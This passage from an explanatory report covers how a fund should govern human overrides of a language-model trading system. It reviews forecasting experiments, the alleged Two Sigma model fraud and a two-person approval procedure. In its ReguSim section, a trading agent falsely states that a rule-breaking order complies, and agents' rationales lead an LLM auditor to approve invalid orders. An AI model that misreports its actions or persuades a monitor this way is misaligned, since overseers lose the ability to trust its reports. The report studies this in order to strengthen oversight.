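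One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw all the forecasts and could use them as they liked.

Across the studies, people were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. How much they could adjust it made little difference to their choice. In the third study, people with tight limits on their adjustments were about as satisfied as people with no limits, and over time the limits led to better forecasts.

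The improvement came from people using a model they would otherwise have ignored. Their adjustments were not necessarily good, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which such adjustments often made forecasts worse. A quantitative fund already trades on its model by default, so it has less to gain from letting staff adjust the model and can still lose money on bad adjustments. The finding about tight limits is more useful to the fund, which could, for example, require extra approval for any edit that would have changed more than two of SHARP's ten positions on a typical day.

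None of these experiments involved money managers or loan officers overriding a live model. Zhang and Li's AllPath system comes closer, but it traded without real money, and they did not report whether removing rules improved returns. The data scientists who edited a loan model by hand disagreed about which patterns to remove. A firm that wants to know whether its overrides help will have to track the results.

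### Explanations can persuade a reviewer

Firms may also use a language model to check a proposed trade or edit. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models audit orders from other language models. In a simulated market, trading agents submitted orders with written explanations, and a conventional program rejected any order that broke the rules or that the agent could not afford. The rules included limits on daily price moves, on borrowing and on reselling shares bought the same day.

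One agent noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, above the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. The program blocked the sale.

Luo and colleagues gave four language models 256 past orders, half of which the program had rejected, and asked whether each order was acceptable. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a rejected order. The second column shows the results when the model also saw the trading agent's rationale, and the third shows the results when it saw the rationale and was told to check the order explicitly.

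| Auditor | Rules, account and order | With rationale | With rationale and explicit checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.3% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of the 128 orders it should have rejected (6.25%) without the rationale, 19 (14.84%) with it, and 2 (1.56%) with both the rationale and instructions to check. It never rejected a valid order in these tests, so the low error rate with instructions did not come from rejecting everything. For the other three auditors, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence that explanations mislead auditors comes mainly from one model. The experiment also can't show whether the rationale's persuasive content or just the extra text caused the additional errors.

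All the wrongly accepted orders should have been rejected because of cash, holdings or borrowing limits. Ordinary code can check these limits exactly, so a firm has no reason to leave them to a language model or an employee.

Labels can mislead a reviewer too. In a separate test, the same four models looked for market manipulation in trading records. Their detection scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when account names that hinted at the trader's role were replaced with neutral ones. A rule's name could similarly influence someone reviewing an edit. SHARP's `temporal_priced_in` rule, for instance, kept its name after optimisation reversed its meaning.

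### Doubts about the human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve a system's decisions before they take effect. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned this safeguard. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

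The time required supports their doubts. SHARP takes ten positions a day, or about 2,500 a year. A portfolio manager who spent two minutes on each would need 84 hours a year, and most of the time she would have no good reason to disagree with the model. Approving each of the order-book transformer's forecasts would be impossible. The experiments suggest that even a reviewer with enough time would miss many of the mistakes.

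Overrides are much rarer than trades, and each one affects many later trades. If a firm edits its rubric once a week, a second person could spend two hours on every edit and use only about 100 hours a year. That seems a better use of human judgement than approving individual trades. Accountability for an override is also clear, because the firm can name who proposed it, who approved it and who must check the results.

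### Changes without approval at Two Sigma

The Two Sigma case shows what can happen when one person can change a live model alone. The firm settled with the SEC in January 2025, and on 11 September 2025 the authorities brought civil and criminal cases against a former employee, Jian Wu. The allegations against him remain unproven.

According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told Two Sigma that at least 14 models were producing unique forecasts when he had changed them to effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. The SEC alleges that these changes caused the losses the firm later repaid to clients.

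Copied forecasts can be profitable and still harm a client. Suppose a fund splits its money equally between two models, each with a volatility of 10% a year. If the models are independent, the fund's volatility is about 7.1%. If the second model copies the first, the fund's volatility is 10%, so the client bears about 40% more risk than the firm intended, and the second model adds no information.

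In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu avoided detection by secretly changing his models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. He also allegedly tested the models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. The firm paid him about $23 million in inflated year-end compensation. When it discovered the scheme, he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

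Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, and described him as a fugitive. In his own filing, Wu blamed the firm's inadequate controls, which he attributed to a dispute between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel (Bloomberg's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025)). Wu had an interest in blaming the firm, but the SEC had also found that Two Sigma left known weaknesses unaddressed for more than four years.

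Readable rules would not have prevented this. A rubric is at least as easy to change as a set of parameters, and someone could turn a 70% cut into a 7% cut by deleting one character. A reviewer would understand that change immediately, but she would have to know to look for it. A firm can automate the check by storing the approved version where its developers cannot edit it. Before each session, software would compare the live version with the approved one and block trading if they differed.

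### A procedure for overrides

Anyone who wants to edit a rule should first write down the reason, the evidence and the expected effect, including which kinds of stocks will change score and about how many positions will differ. They should do this before running any test, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. If the scores of other kinds of stocks change in the test, they have misunderstood either the rule or the model.

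The next step is a replay, which runs the edited and unedited versions on the same past data. SHARP tests its own edits in a similar way but does not test manual edits. Someone other than the person who proposed the edit should choose the replay dates, given the allegation that Wu tested his models on misleading data.

A language model may give different answers to identical inputs, so a firm replaying one should also run the unedited version twice to see how much the portfolio changes by chance. The model's training data may also include what happened on the test dates, so the replay should use dates after that data ends. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the models' training data ended.

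A second person, whose pay should not depend on the model's profits, then approves or rejects the edit. The apartment experiments and ReguSim suggest that she should look at the edit and write down her own estimate of its effect before reading the proposer's reason. She should also work through a list of specific checks, including which stocks would enter the portfolio and how its industry exposures would change.

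Getting approval from two people takes time, so the firm needs a different rule for emergencies. One authorised person should be able to stop the model or cut all its positions from outside the model. Editing a rule should still require two people, even if the edit appears to reduce risk, because removing one stock from a ranked portfolio can bring in a more volatile one.

Every override also needs an expiry date, after which the original rule returns unless someone makes the case for renewing the edit. Without an expiry date, a temporary correction can easily outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Until the override expires, the firm runs the unedited version in parallel on the same data without sending its orders to the market. For SHARP, this adds only 16 assessments a day, one for each stock.

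Finally, the firm needs records that let someone else reconstruct the decision. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record, including the inputs with the times they arrived, the exact version of the model and its instructions, and who approved or overrode each order and why. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision.

They treat an agent's own explanation as a claim to test and give the most weight to records from outside the firm, such as a broker's statement. In their fictional example, an agent's records show 3,000 Nvidia shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The people who make an override should likewise not be able to alter the record later.

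### A completed record

The record below is an invented example for SHARP's technology rubric. The analyst rule multiplies the weight of an upgrade by 1.3 if the upgrade comes from a top-tier bank. The manager wants to remove this extra weight for 60 trading days because of a problem with the news feed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edit | `news_analyst_rating`: change the multiplier for top-tier banks from 1.3 to 1.0 (rubric version 14 becomes 15) |
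| Proposed by | Portfolio manager, 26 May 2026 |
| Reason | Since April, the feed has carried several reworded articles about each upgrade, so the model may count one upgrade several times |
| Evidence | Three or more articles about the same upgrade in 31 of 40 cases in April and May, against 6 of 40 in February and March |
| Expected effect | Scores fall by up to 23% for stocks with a top-tier upgrade and do not change for others; one purchase differs on fewer than half of days |
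| Replay | 60 trading days to 22 May, chosen by the risk team, using the same version of the language model; one of the five purchases differed on 20 days, compared with 4 days between two runs of version 14 |
| Second approver | Risk manager, 28 May; approved after making her own estimate |
| Approver's finding | Reworded articles also count towards the three-article minimum, so the cap on confidence may not apply when it should; the manager will propose a separate edit |
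| In force | From the open on 1 June to the close on 25 August 2026 |
| Ends early if | Purchases differ on more than 4 days when no stock has a top-tier upgrade |
| Parallel run | Version 14 scores the same news every day but does not trade |
| Review | 26 August: purchases differed on 22 days, all with a top-tier upgrade; the edited portfolio returned 0.6 percentage points more; the supplier corrected the feed on 25 August, so the edit expired and the multiplier returned to 1.3 |

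The expected 23% comes from the multiplier, since 1 − 1/1.3 = 0.23. This figure assumes the language model applies the multiplier once to the whole prediction. If the firm trades in the EU, the edit may also count as a material change that the firm has to test and authorise.

The case for this override rests on article counts, not returns. The share of upgrades with three or more articles rose from 15% to 78%, a difference of more than five standard errors. Staff could establish this by reading 80 sets of headlines. If the manager had written only that the analyst rule was losing money, she might have needed years of data to support that claim.

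The second approver found a problem the manager had missed. Three versions of the same story can satisfy SHARP's minimum of three articles, so a stock with little real news can look well covered. Both rules are easy to read, but someone has to consider the faulty feed and the second rule together to notice this.

The parallel run cannot show whether the edit was profitable. When one of the five purchases differs, the two portfolios' returns differ by about 0.4% a day, under the assumptions used in the discussion of tracing losses. Over 22 such days, the standard deviation of the total difference is 0.4% × √22, or about 1.9 percentage points, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance. If the edit added an average of 0.05% on each day it mattered, that average gain would take 256 such days to reach two standard errors, or nearly three years at 22 days in every 60.

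The parallel run can show much sooner whether the edit behaves as the manager expected. If the purchases had often differed on days without upgrades, the reviewer would have known within weeks that the edit was affecting other parts of the model, regardless of what the portfolio had earned.

A firm has to combine the results of many overrides to find out whether they make money. Suppose a manager's overrides beat the unedited model 60% of the time. If the results are independent, she would need about 100 overrides for her record to be two standard errors above 50%. The firm would have to count every override, including the failures. It could also compare overrides made for different reasons, such as data faults and opinions about the market, but each group would need just as many overrides to judge.
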